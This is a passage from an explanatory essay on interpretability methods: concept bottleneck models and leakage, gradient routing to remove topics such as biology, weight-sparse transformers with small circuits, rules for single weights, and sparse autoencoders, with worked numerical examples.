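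Corrections also take work, which most tests ignore. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) proposes subtracting this work from the work the model saves. In one of its artificial tasks, a model checks a completed Sudoku using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. A valid board must pass all 27 checks, so a model that gets each concept wrong 1 per cent of the time will reject 24 per cent of valid boards if its errors are independent. The model can pass boards it is unsure about to a person, who checks a few concepts instead of the whole board. If this raises the share of boards the model decides from 20 to 40 per cent, and people check an average of two concepts per board, the net saving is 0.40 − 2/27, or about 33 per cent of the work.

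### What a score of 0.83 can carry

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, because it is a number with many decimal places and the label predictor can use all of them. Researchers call this extra information leakage. Corrections assume that the score contains only information about the named concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration of leakage and found that the obvious remedies did not fully work.

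Suppose two equally common species match on every named concept, and both have a white underside. The concept predictor gives "white underside" a score of 0.83 for species A and 0.80 for species B. If the label predictor computes

log-odds of A = 200 × (score − 0.815)

the result is 3 for species A and −3 for species B, so the right species gets 95 per cent each time. Yet the named concepts cannot separate the two species at all.

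Joint training rewards this because the answer error falls by more than the concept error rises. The usual concept error is −ln(score) when the concept is present, so lowering the score for species B from 0.83 to 0.80 adds only 0.037. The answer error, calculated the same way, falls from 0.69 to 0.05. Concept accuracy doesn't change because both scores still count as "yes".

Now a person looks at a bird of species B that the model has classified correctly, confirms that its underside is white, and sets the score to 1. Although this information is accurate, it raises the log-odds to 37, and the model now wrongly assigns species A a probability of almost 1.

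In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez describe a similar case in which a network gives "fur" a slightly higher score than "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs. The information hidden in a concept's score can be unrelated to the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

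Sequential training does not reward such codes, because the concept predictor never receives the error on the answer. Leakage can still occur, so the term "zero-leakage", which *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* uses for this protocol, is too strong. If species B has a slightly greyer underside, the predictor may still give it 0.80, and a label predictor trained afterwards can use the difference. Havasi and colleagues say that leakage occurs with both sequential and joint training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage to the training goal, which makes the scores contain each concept but does not exclude other information.

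Researchers measure leakage in several ways. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the information that the scores contain about the answer beyond what the yes-or-no concepts contain:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c stands for the yes-or-no concepts, and ĉ stands for the scores. In the white-underside example, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. In this example, the two accuracies are 100 per cent and 50 per cent, a surplus of 50 percentage points.

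*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* trains one simple classifier on the true values of the few concepts that correlate least with the answer, and another on the predicted scores for those concepts. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A model that used the scores was still highly accurate, while one that used only yes-or-no concepts fell to about 50 per cent, as expected with uninformative concepts.

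A designer can also penalise extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty raised the accuracy of both answers and concepts, and that it reduced leakage even when many concepts were missing. The developers tested their own method, and the results depend on the leakage scores used.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

According to Skirzyński and colleagues, 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used the bird photographs. High accuracy is hard to interpret in most of these tests because of how the concepts were labeled. Koh and colleagues considered the original labels too noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even in a photograph that shows only its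 head.

A model can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up that species' list of concepts. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the original labels for each photograph only about 82 per cent of the time. A model that reported only what the original annotator saw would therefore score about 82 per cent on the voted labels. Bottleneck models score about 95 per cent, so they must be predicting many concepts from the species rather than from the part of the bird that the concept names.

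To find out how much the concepts could explain, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels instead of the pictures. The best identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. This is not a strict limit, because each picture was labelled by a single crowdworker, sometimes wrongly, and a good image network may detect differences that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But it is far below the 70 per cent or more that the image models reach.

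They then limited how much of the picture each score could depend on. The last column of the table shows how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores alone. All these models learned from the voted labels.

| Area behind each score | Training | Concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
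| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Using small patches instead of the whole picture lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the lost species accuracy therefore probably came from information elsewhere in the picture. Joint training then raises species accuracy by 12 points and lowers concept accuracy by 20, which is what leakage would produce. Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the image network may alter more than the visible area, so the table can't show exactly how much of the accuracy is due to each cause.

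Even a score based on a small patch can come from the wrong patch. When the model learned from the voted labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80 per cent of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18 per cent of the time and often peaked on the head, which is the best clue to the species. With the original labels, scores for head concepts peaked in the right place 59 per cent of the time and those for body concepts 46 per cent, but those for tail and leg concepts still did so less than a tenth of the time.

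Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that each concept names. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, so information from the blurred part was reaching the prediction without passing through that concept's score. A separate test supports this: a simple classifier identified 69.7 per cent of the species from the model's scores alone, and 75.0 per cent when it also had the model's internal lists of numbers.

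These scores have correct labels on most test pictures but often fail to track the concepts they are named after. Concept accuracy cannot reveal this problem because the test labels contain the same shortcut as the training labels.

### Hard concepts and side channels

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor stops leakage through decimal places. In the earlier example, 0.83 and 0.80 both become 1, so the code disappears. But rounding also removes legitimate doubt, such as that expressed by a score of 0.55 for a bill that is half in shadow.

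How much accuracy is lost by rounding the concept scores depends on the labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model on the original labels for each picture, a simple classifier identified 57.2 per cent of the species from its scores and 52.1 per cent from the rounded scores. For the concept embedding model, the figures were 52.2 and 38.8 per cent. With the voted labels, rounding lowered accuracy by less than one point for both models. There, the list of 112 zeros and ones works as a code for the species, since even ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations, more than enough for 200 species. A model that recognises a species can output its code without looking at any of the parts, so rounding does not guarantee that the concepts match their names. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also points out that rounded concepts can leak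 information through concepts that are irrelevant to the answer.

Havasi and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of hard models to two shortcomings, one of which is that a concept predictor usually estimates each concept separately. If a picture could show either fur or scales, the predictor may give each a 50 per cent chance. Drawing the two independently then gives an animal with both a quarter of the time. They fix this by predicting the concepts in order, so that the prediction for scales depends on the result for fur.

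The other shortcoming is that the list of concepts may be incomplete. No rounding or ordering can separate two species that match on every named concept. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no units that people have not named, and let training decide what they contain. They measure how far the named concepts suffice by

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the information about the answer in the concepts, divided by the information in the concepts and the picture together. For example, four equally common species take two bits to identify. If the picture always settles the species but the concepts only divide the four into two pairs, the completeness is 1/2. A second small network can estimate the side channel's values from the concepts, so a user can also ask for an answer that doesn't use the picture's own values.

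*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete concept lists are normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, and that some leakage is therefore necessary. In one test, a model with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model with the same concepts and no unnamed units. Both models predicted the named concepts equally well.

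Extra units can make corrections useless, because the label predictor may learn to ignore the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel might implicitly contain the concept a person is trying to correct. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga replaces the concept scores with their true values during training and penalises any error in the resulting answer. This encourages the label predictor to use the concept values that a person would correct. With a strong penalty, the model with 500 extra units improved steadily as he corrected more concepts, and it stayed more accurate than the model without extra units.

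He also compared which weights the two label predictors relied on. For each species, the two models had on average 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, about the same as two copies of the model without extra units. Without the penalty, they had only 2.0 in common. He concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable.

I think this shows that a side channel need not ruin corrections, which is valuable, but it sets aside the bottleneck's intended guarantee. Anyone who has the 22 scores and the smaller model's weights can work out its answer. For the larger model they also need 500 numbers that mean nothing to them, and the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that many of the answers depend on these numbers. Together, 500 small weights on unnamed units can outweigh five large ones on familiar concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model limited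 to an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain the species either, and that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more useful than one of an inaccurate model. This is convincing for identifying birds, but for a decision that somebody has to justify in full, the larger model would need a measure of how much the unnamed units contributed.

### Aligning axes, and borrowing labels

Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin introduced in 2020, names some of the axes in a layer of an ordinary image network. It first whitens the layer by shifting and mixing the activations so that each axis has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated. Any rotation of the axes preserves these properties, which is the ambiguity that made the ball's size and brightness impossible to separate. Training then chooses a rotation in which pictures of one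 concept, such as beds, give high values on the first axis, pictures of another give high values on the second, and so on. The remaining axes have no assigned concept, so the network can still carry information that the named axes don't.

JPT quotes Chen's objection to methods that look for concepts after training. These methods assume that the network has learned the concepts and concentrated each on one neuron, and in his experience neither is true. JPT also repeats the developers' claim that whitening steers image networks towards chosen concepts without sacrificing performance. The free axes help to explain why any loss of performance could be small, because they can carry a lot of information outside the named concepts. Naming an axis therefore does not show how much of the network's answer depends on it.

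The requirement that axes be uncorrelated also conflicts with the fact that concepts in pictures can be correlated. Suppose "sheep" and "grass" have a correlation of 0.6. Two uncorrelated axes cannot both match them exactly. If the mismatch is shared equally, each axis can have a correlation of at most 0.95 with its concept. The mismatch is worse for more strongly correlated concepts.

All these methods need concept labels, and each added concept requires another round of labelling. Norrenbrock and colleagues, whose MonoQPM splits features without any named concepts, note that many recent bottleneck models get these labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on general data. A language model can generate concepts for a class, and a model trained on captioned pictures can then score how well each concept fits a picture.

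Taking concept labels from a foundation model instead of from people saves money and loses little accuracy. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that one model built this way identifies 74.06 per cent of the birds, slightly more than the paper's own model with human labels. The paper nevertheless considers the first model's concepts ambiguous to correct, since they may not match what an expert means by the same words. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting the relevant part of the picture left the concept scores of such models at 87 to 90 per cent of their former value. Espinosa Zarlenga writes that these models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, and that they need concepts that people can put into words and the foundation model has learned. A specialist medical sign may meet neither requirement. Testing against the same foundation model can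 also hide errors, because its mistakes would count as correct.

### Language models with named concepts

A language model predicts one token after another, so a bottleneck in it has to serve for every subject that text can be about. The usual design places a layer of concept scores near the output and computes each token's total as a weighted sum:

total for a token = part from named concepts + part from everything else

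The model turns these totals into probabilities for the next token. Raising the score for a concept such as "medicine" should make medical words more likely, and a reader can see which concepts raised the total for a word.

Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues applied this to protein sequences in 2024. Proteins suit the method because databases record many of their properties, and laboratories can test whether a generated protein has them. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and used more than 700 concepts. They reported that it predicted missing parts of a sequence about as well as ordinary models, and that changing a concept score altered the corresponding property about three times as much as other methods did.

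In early 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model for ordinary text with 8 billion parameters. The company says the model has about 33,000 concepts labelled in training, about 100,000 learned without labels, and a remainder that belongs to no concept. It also says that the concepts contribute more than 80 per cent of each token's total, and that the model performs comparably to others trained on several times as much text.

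The 80 per cent includes discovered concepts, which people have to name afterwards, so the share that passes through concepts named in advance must be smaller. Even a share for named concepts alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose the named concepts add 8 to the totals for both "cat" and "dog", and the unnamed part adds 2 to "cat" only. The named concepts supply 80 per cent of the total for "cat", but they do not affect the choice between the two words, because the probabilities depend only on differences between totals. A better measure would be how often the predicted word changes when the unnamed part is set to its average.

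The company's accuracy comparison also can't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because models from different developers differ in their data and design. To measure how much the layer hurts performance, one would train two models of the same size on the same text, with and without it, and compare their losses. An outside group could also repeat the tests that revealed flaws in the bird models, for example by removing every medical word from a passage and checking whether the "medicine" score falls.

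### Reserving weights for a subject

Concept bottlenecks attach names to activations. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, attaches them to groups of weights by controlling which training examples can change them. Ordinary training adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which is how much a small change in the weight would affect the error. Gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a number that depends on the example:

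change in a weight = −(step size) × mask × gradient

For a text about viruses, the mask might be 1 for a reserved region and 0 elsewhere, so that only the reserved region learns from that text. The whole network is still used to make the prediction.

If training on a topic updates only chosen weights, deleting those weights can remove what the model learned about that topic. Suppose a model's prediction for a fact about viruses is *a* + *b*, both weights start at 0, and the correct value is 1. Ordinary training adjusts both equally and ends with 0.5 in each, so deleting *a* still leaves a prediction of 0.5. If texts about viruses update only *a*, training ends with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and deleting *a* removes the fact completely.

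The method can tolerate some missing labels. Suppose that only half of the texts about viruses are labelled, and that the unlabelled half changes both weights. Then a receives twice as many adjustments as b, and training ends with a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. With 90 per cent labelled, b ends at 0.09. Deleting the labelled texts from the training data would work much less well here, because training on the unlabelled ones would continue until a + b reached 1, and the model would learn the whole fact. With routing, the reserved weight a stores most of the fact, which leaves a smaller error to change the rest of the network.

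Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits. Their network compressed each picture into a list of numbers, and they used routing to represent the digits 0 to 4 in one half of the list and 5 to 9 in the other. In later tests on language models, they reserved weights for a subject, trained the model, and then deleted those weights. This worked for one topic in children's stories and for virology in a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Labeling only part of the relevant text was enough to concentrate the knowledge in the reserved weights.

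Igor Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version in 2025. They trained models on stories in two languages and removed one language, then trained a model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better trade-off between removing the chosen subject and keeping everything else than the original version or deleting the labelled texts did. Some of the knowledge still leaked into the shared weights, as it does in the two-weight model.

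Restoring the model's knowledge of biology by further training took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. This slow recovery is better evidence of removal than a wrong answer to a biology question, since a model can retain knowledge that no longer appears in its answers.

Routing reduces the model's general ability, because a text about biology also contains grammar, arithmetic and facts about other subjects, and the shared weights learn none of this from it. Deleting the reserved region then also removes whatever that region had learned about these things. The loss should be greatest for neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, where it is also hardest to decide which texts to label as biology.

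The name on a reserved region covers much more than the name on a concept score. The label "biology" marks where a body of knowledge is, but the thousands or millions of weights inside the region remain unlabelled. A developer can keep or remove the region but cannot use it to look up what the model has learned about a particular enzyme. Other researchers aim for finer control by training a network's activations to match the variables of a human-written causal model, and they check the match by swapping activations between inputs.

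## Training networks with few connections

With concept bottlenecks and gradient routing, a designer has to choose the names before training. A designer can instead limit the number of connections, hoping each part of the network becomes simple enough to name afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In their sparsest models, about 999 in 1,000 weights are zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places.

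### Keeping only the largest weights

Training begins with a dense network, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero. After each update, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps is the same for every matrix and shrinks steadily over the first half of training until it reaches the target.

A missing connection can return, because the program still calculates an adjustment for every weight, including those at zero. Suppose an update changes a kept weight from −0.05 to −0.04 and another weight from 0 to 0.06. If the program can keep only one of them, it keeps the weight at 0.06 and sets the other to zero.

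The limit on nonzero weights discourages the network from spreading a concept over many activations. If a concept occupies one channel (a single number) of the residual stream, a neuron needs only one weight to read it. If the concept is a direction across 50 channels, reading it exactly takes 50 weights. Unlike in the toy model of superposition, where dimensions were scarce and weights were not limited, the designer here can add dimensions without adding nonzero weights.

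Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network, but left one part dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The model uses this table to adjust its scores for the next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each one has an obvious meaning. Because of the table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other.

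### A circuit that closes strings

A circuit is a part of a network that can do a task without the rest. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one of them, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

A second program finds the circuit for a task by learning which nodes it can delete. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Deleting a node means fixing its activation at the average over the training text. The program deletes as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token.

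The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins in the first MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. One neuron there, which Gao and colleagues call a "quote detector", is positive on both single and double opening quotation marks. Another, the "quote type classifier", is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

An attention head in a later layer then carries the type of mark to the end of the string. A head multiplies a number from the current token, the query, by a number from each earlier token, the key. It converts the products into shares that add up to 1, then averages a third number from each token, the value, weighted by those shares. In this circuit the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type classifier, and the query is nearly constant.

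Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query is 1, and that the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of nine other tokens. The shares of attention are proportional to e⁶, about 403, for the opening mark and 1 for each other token, so the mark gets 98 per cent. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98. A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single one.

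Gao and colleagues tested whether the query could be treated as constant. Replacing it with a fixed number throughout the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that link the two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Only some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, so a name that fits a node in this task may be incomplete elsewhere. Even after the program had isolated a circuit, interpreting it took a researcher about a day.

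A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. One channel is active on every opening bracket. An attention head averages this channel over all the tokens so far, and a later head uses a high average to detect nesting.

Because the model averages opening brackets over all the tokens, the result depends on the list's length as well as its nesting. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two among 10 gives 0.2, but a nested list with two among 40 gives only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets instead of one. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on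 long lists.

### Circuit size and capability

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given loss. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

If the total number of weights stays the same and fewer of them may be nonzero, the circuits shrink but the model predicts less well. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. It has more possible connections to choose from and fewer nonzero connections per neuron. Training for longer also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

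Circuit size is also an imperfect measure of how well people can understand a circuit. For more complicated tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread across several nodes that also had other functions. Some activations carried information in their exact value, as the average in the bracket circuit does, so knowing when such a node is active is not enough to explain it.

### Does the intact model use these circuits?

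In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. The circuits looked interpretable, but some did not describe what the intact model was doing.

In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "when Rita ran" with "he" or "she". Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time, though the real task needed only about 10 nodes.

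A reader of the post suggested how this can happen. Suppose four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the score for some word. In the intact model they cancel out, but if a program deletes the two negative ones, the total becomes 5. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the program can produce almost any answer just by deleting some of them.

Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Names based on the pruned circuit would therefore have been wrong for these nodes in the original model.

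Pruned circuits could also behave differently from the original model on new sentences. In another task, the right pronoun, "him" or "her", matched the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. Many of the circuits from the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss gave it a probability close to zero.

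Part of the trouble may come from Drori's choice to delete nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average. Drori did this because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori also stressed that the results are evidence against the pruning method but provide little evidence about training with sparse weights.

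Most of this criticism does not apply to the bracket circuit, because Gao and colleagues tested their prediction on the unpruned model. They concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. A small circuit should therefore count as a hypothesis until someone has used it to predict what the whole model does.

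### A rule for a single weight

Studying one weight at a time over all kinds of text avoids the need for pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) took this approach in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, asking whether a short rule can describe when a given weight matters. Such a rule comes closer than a circuit does to naming a parameter the way the designer of a regression names the age coefficient.

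Their procedure first sets the weight to zero and records where in the text the model's predictions change most. It then gives these places to a language model, which writes candidate rules, usually 100 for each weight. Each rule is a short Python function that looks at the current token and up to eight tokens on either side. For example, a rule might return true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

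The program then tests each rule by restoring the weight only at the tokens where the rule is true, and keeping it at zero everywhere else. It also does the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule is false. If L is the average loss,

recovery = 1 − (L with the weight restored where the rule is true − L intact) / (L with the weight at zero − L intact)

Inverse is the same formula with the weight restored where the rule is false. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, and

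score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

The following loss values are invented. The intact model has a loss of 2.3000, and setting the weight to zero raises it to 2.3010. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3001, so recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3008, so inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.8. If restoring the weight only where the rule is false had lowered the loss to 2.3004, inverse would be 0.6 and the score 0.4, because much of the weight's effect would occur where the rule doesn't apply.

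A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of the tokens. Without the limit on coverage, a rule that picked 95 per cent of tokens at random would pass, because it would restore about 95 per cent of the weight's effect and score about 0.95, though it explains nothing. With the limit, a random rule can be expected to score at most about 0.5.

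One weight in the Python model of Gao and colleagues passes easily, because the rule that the current token is "import" or "from" has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A few rules have a recovery above 1. Restoring one weight in Drori's sparse model only around the word "as" gave a recovery of 1.22, which means that the model predicted better than when it was intact, so the weight must do some harm elsewhere.

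### How many weights have a rule

The best of 100 candidates may have scored well by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the rules again on text that the language model had not seen. Their strict test used ten separate samples of unseen text. A weight passed only if its score reached the threshold and was reliably better than the score expected of a weight with no rule.

| Model | Training text | Sampled nonzero weights that passed |
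|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In that pair, sparse training made the share of weights with a reliable rule about six times as large.

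Two versions of the study's abstract give higher figures for the sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent in one and 17 to 35 per cent in the other, against 5 to 9 per cent for the dense ones. These ranges apparently count weights whose rules passed on unseen text, without also requiring the rules to be reliable. That requirement affects dense models most. When the text changed, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights remained in the sparse models, but only 47 per cent remained in the dense Pythia-70m, so much of what had looked interpretable in that model depended on the sample of text.

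The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Using a different language model changed them by up to 30 percentage points, but sparse models always did better than dense ones, so that comparison is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Some weights probably fail only because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, since the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Even these rules cannot easily express that a word refers to a person, or that a bracket opened 50 tokens ago. Weights with very small effects also rarely pass, perhaps because there is too little to measure.

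Rules for single weights can add detail to a neuron's name. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers of one, two and three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that looked like a speech-verb detector has some weights that raise its activation on "said" and "whispered", others that lower it on "thought" and "believed", and several that matter at commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" is correct for the neuron's strongest activations but leaves out most of these details.

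All four models in the study are small. More importantly, a rule specifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. The "import" rule alone doesn't show which next tokens the weight makes more likely, whereas the age coefficient in a regression gives both the direction and the size of an effect. At least 85 per cent of the connections that exist also have no reliable rule so far. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most parameters in a sparse model are explained if one counts the zeros, which is true, but only in the sense that those connections don't exist.

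### The cost, and ways around it

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to use. This is partly because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers about 16 times faster than they do other arithmetic, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered through its matrices. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

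They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and a much larger model of this kind does not seem to have appeared since. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao wrote that having to train a new model was a downside, but that his team accepted it because the resulting circuits were so clean. He was less interested in using sparse training to build models for people to use.

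For that reason, the team also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. One half of each bridge converts dense activations into sparse ones, and the other half converts them back. During training, the program runs the dense model up to some layer, translates its activations, and finishes the calculation in the sparse model. It also starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one. In both cases, the result should match the dense model's own predictions.

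The bridges let a researcher change a named activation in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. To test this with the quote type classifier, Gao and colleagues gave the models a string that opened with a double quote, set the classifier's channel to its value for a single quote, and translated the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they used a channel that distinguishes lines ending in a colon, such as "while True:", from lines like "return True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

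These two hand-picked examples show that a direction in the dense model controls the expected behaviour, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps as the sparse one. Training a sparse partner for everything a large model does would also take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only for a narrow kind of behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception.

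Another option is to limit how many neurons are active at once instead of how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero. To measure how well the neurons could be named, they had a language model describe what activated each of 100 neurons and use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

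Extra width was not the main reason, because a dense model with as many neurons reached only 66.7 per cent. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the narrower dense model to match its loss. It also has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models and estimated that keeping the loss the same with 8 active neurons instead of 64 requires about 2.3 times the width. They take this as a sign that larger interpretable models may be feasible, but nobody has checked the formula on a large model or on more varied text.

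The connections between neurons remain dense in this design, so a reader can often tell when a neuron is active but may have to follow thousands of weights to find out why. Small circuits still exist for single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95 per cent of that figure. When Korznikov and colleagues removed only those 11, the model still gave "eat" a probability of about 20 per cent, so other neurons also contribute.

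Sparse connections may also be obtainable without training a sparse model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones. It replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, but only one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

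## Finding features in trained networks with sparse autoencoders

Most networks that people want to understand are dense and already trained. If such a network stores its features in superposition, the features are overlapping directions in its activations, and only a few are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with one hidden layer, designed to recover these directions.

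### How the method works

A researcher first runs a language model on a large amount of text and records the activations x of one layer at every token. The encoder of the SAE turns x into a much longer list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights and constants of the SAE to minimise

squared length of (x − x̂) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

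averaged over all the tokens. The language model itself does not change. The first term measures the error in rebuilding x. The second makes every active entry costly, so for any given token most entries of f end up at zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the layer's activations, and the matching entry of f gives its strength. Researchers call each such pair a feature, although it is really a guess at a feature of the original network. The program keeps every column at length 1, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

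For example, the triangle from the toy model of superposition stores three features in two hidden variables, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the encoder's three rows and the decoder's three columns are these same directions, and the constants are zero. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are x = (−1, 1.73). Multiplying x by the encoder gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns this into f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is x.

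The first hidden variable would also have been −1 if the third feature had been present instead, so it has no single meaning. The second entry of f is nonzero only when the second feature is present. But when the first two features are present together, the SAE recovers each at only half its strength, as the toy model did, and a quarter of the squared length of x is missing from the rebuilt version.

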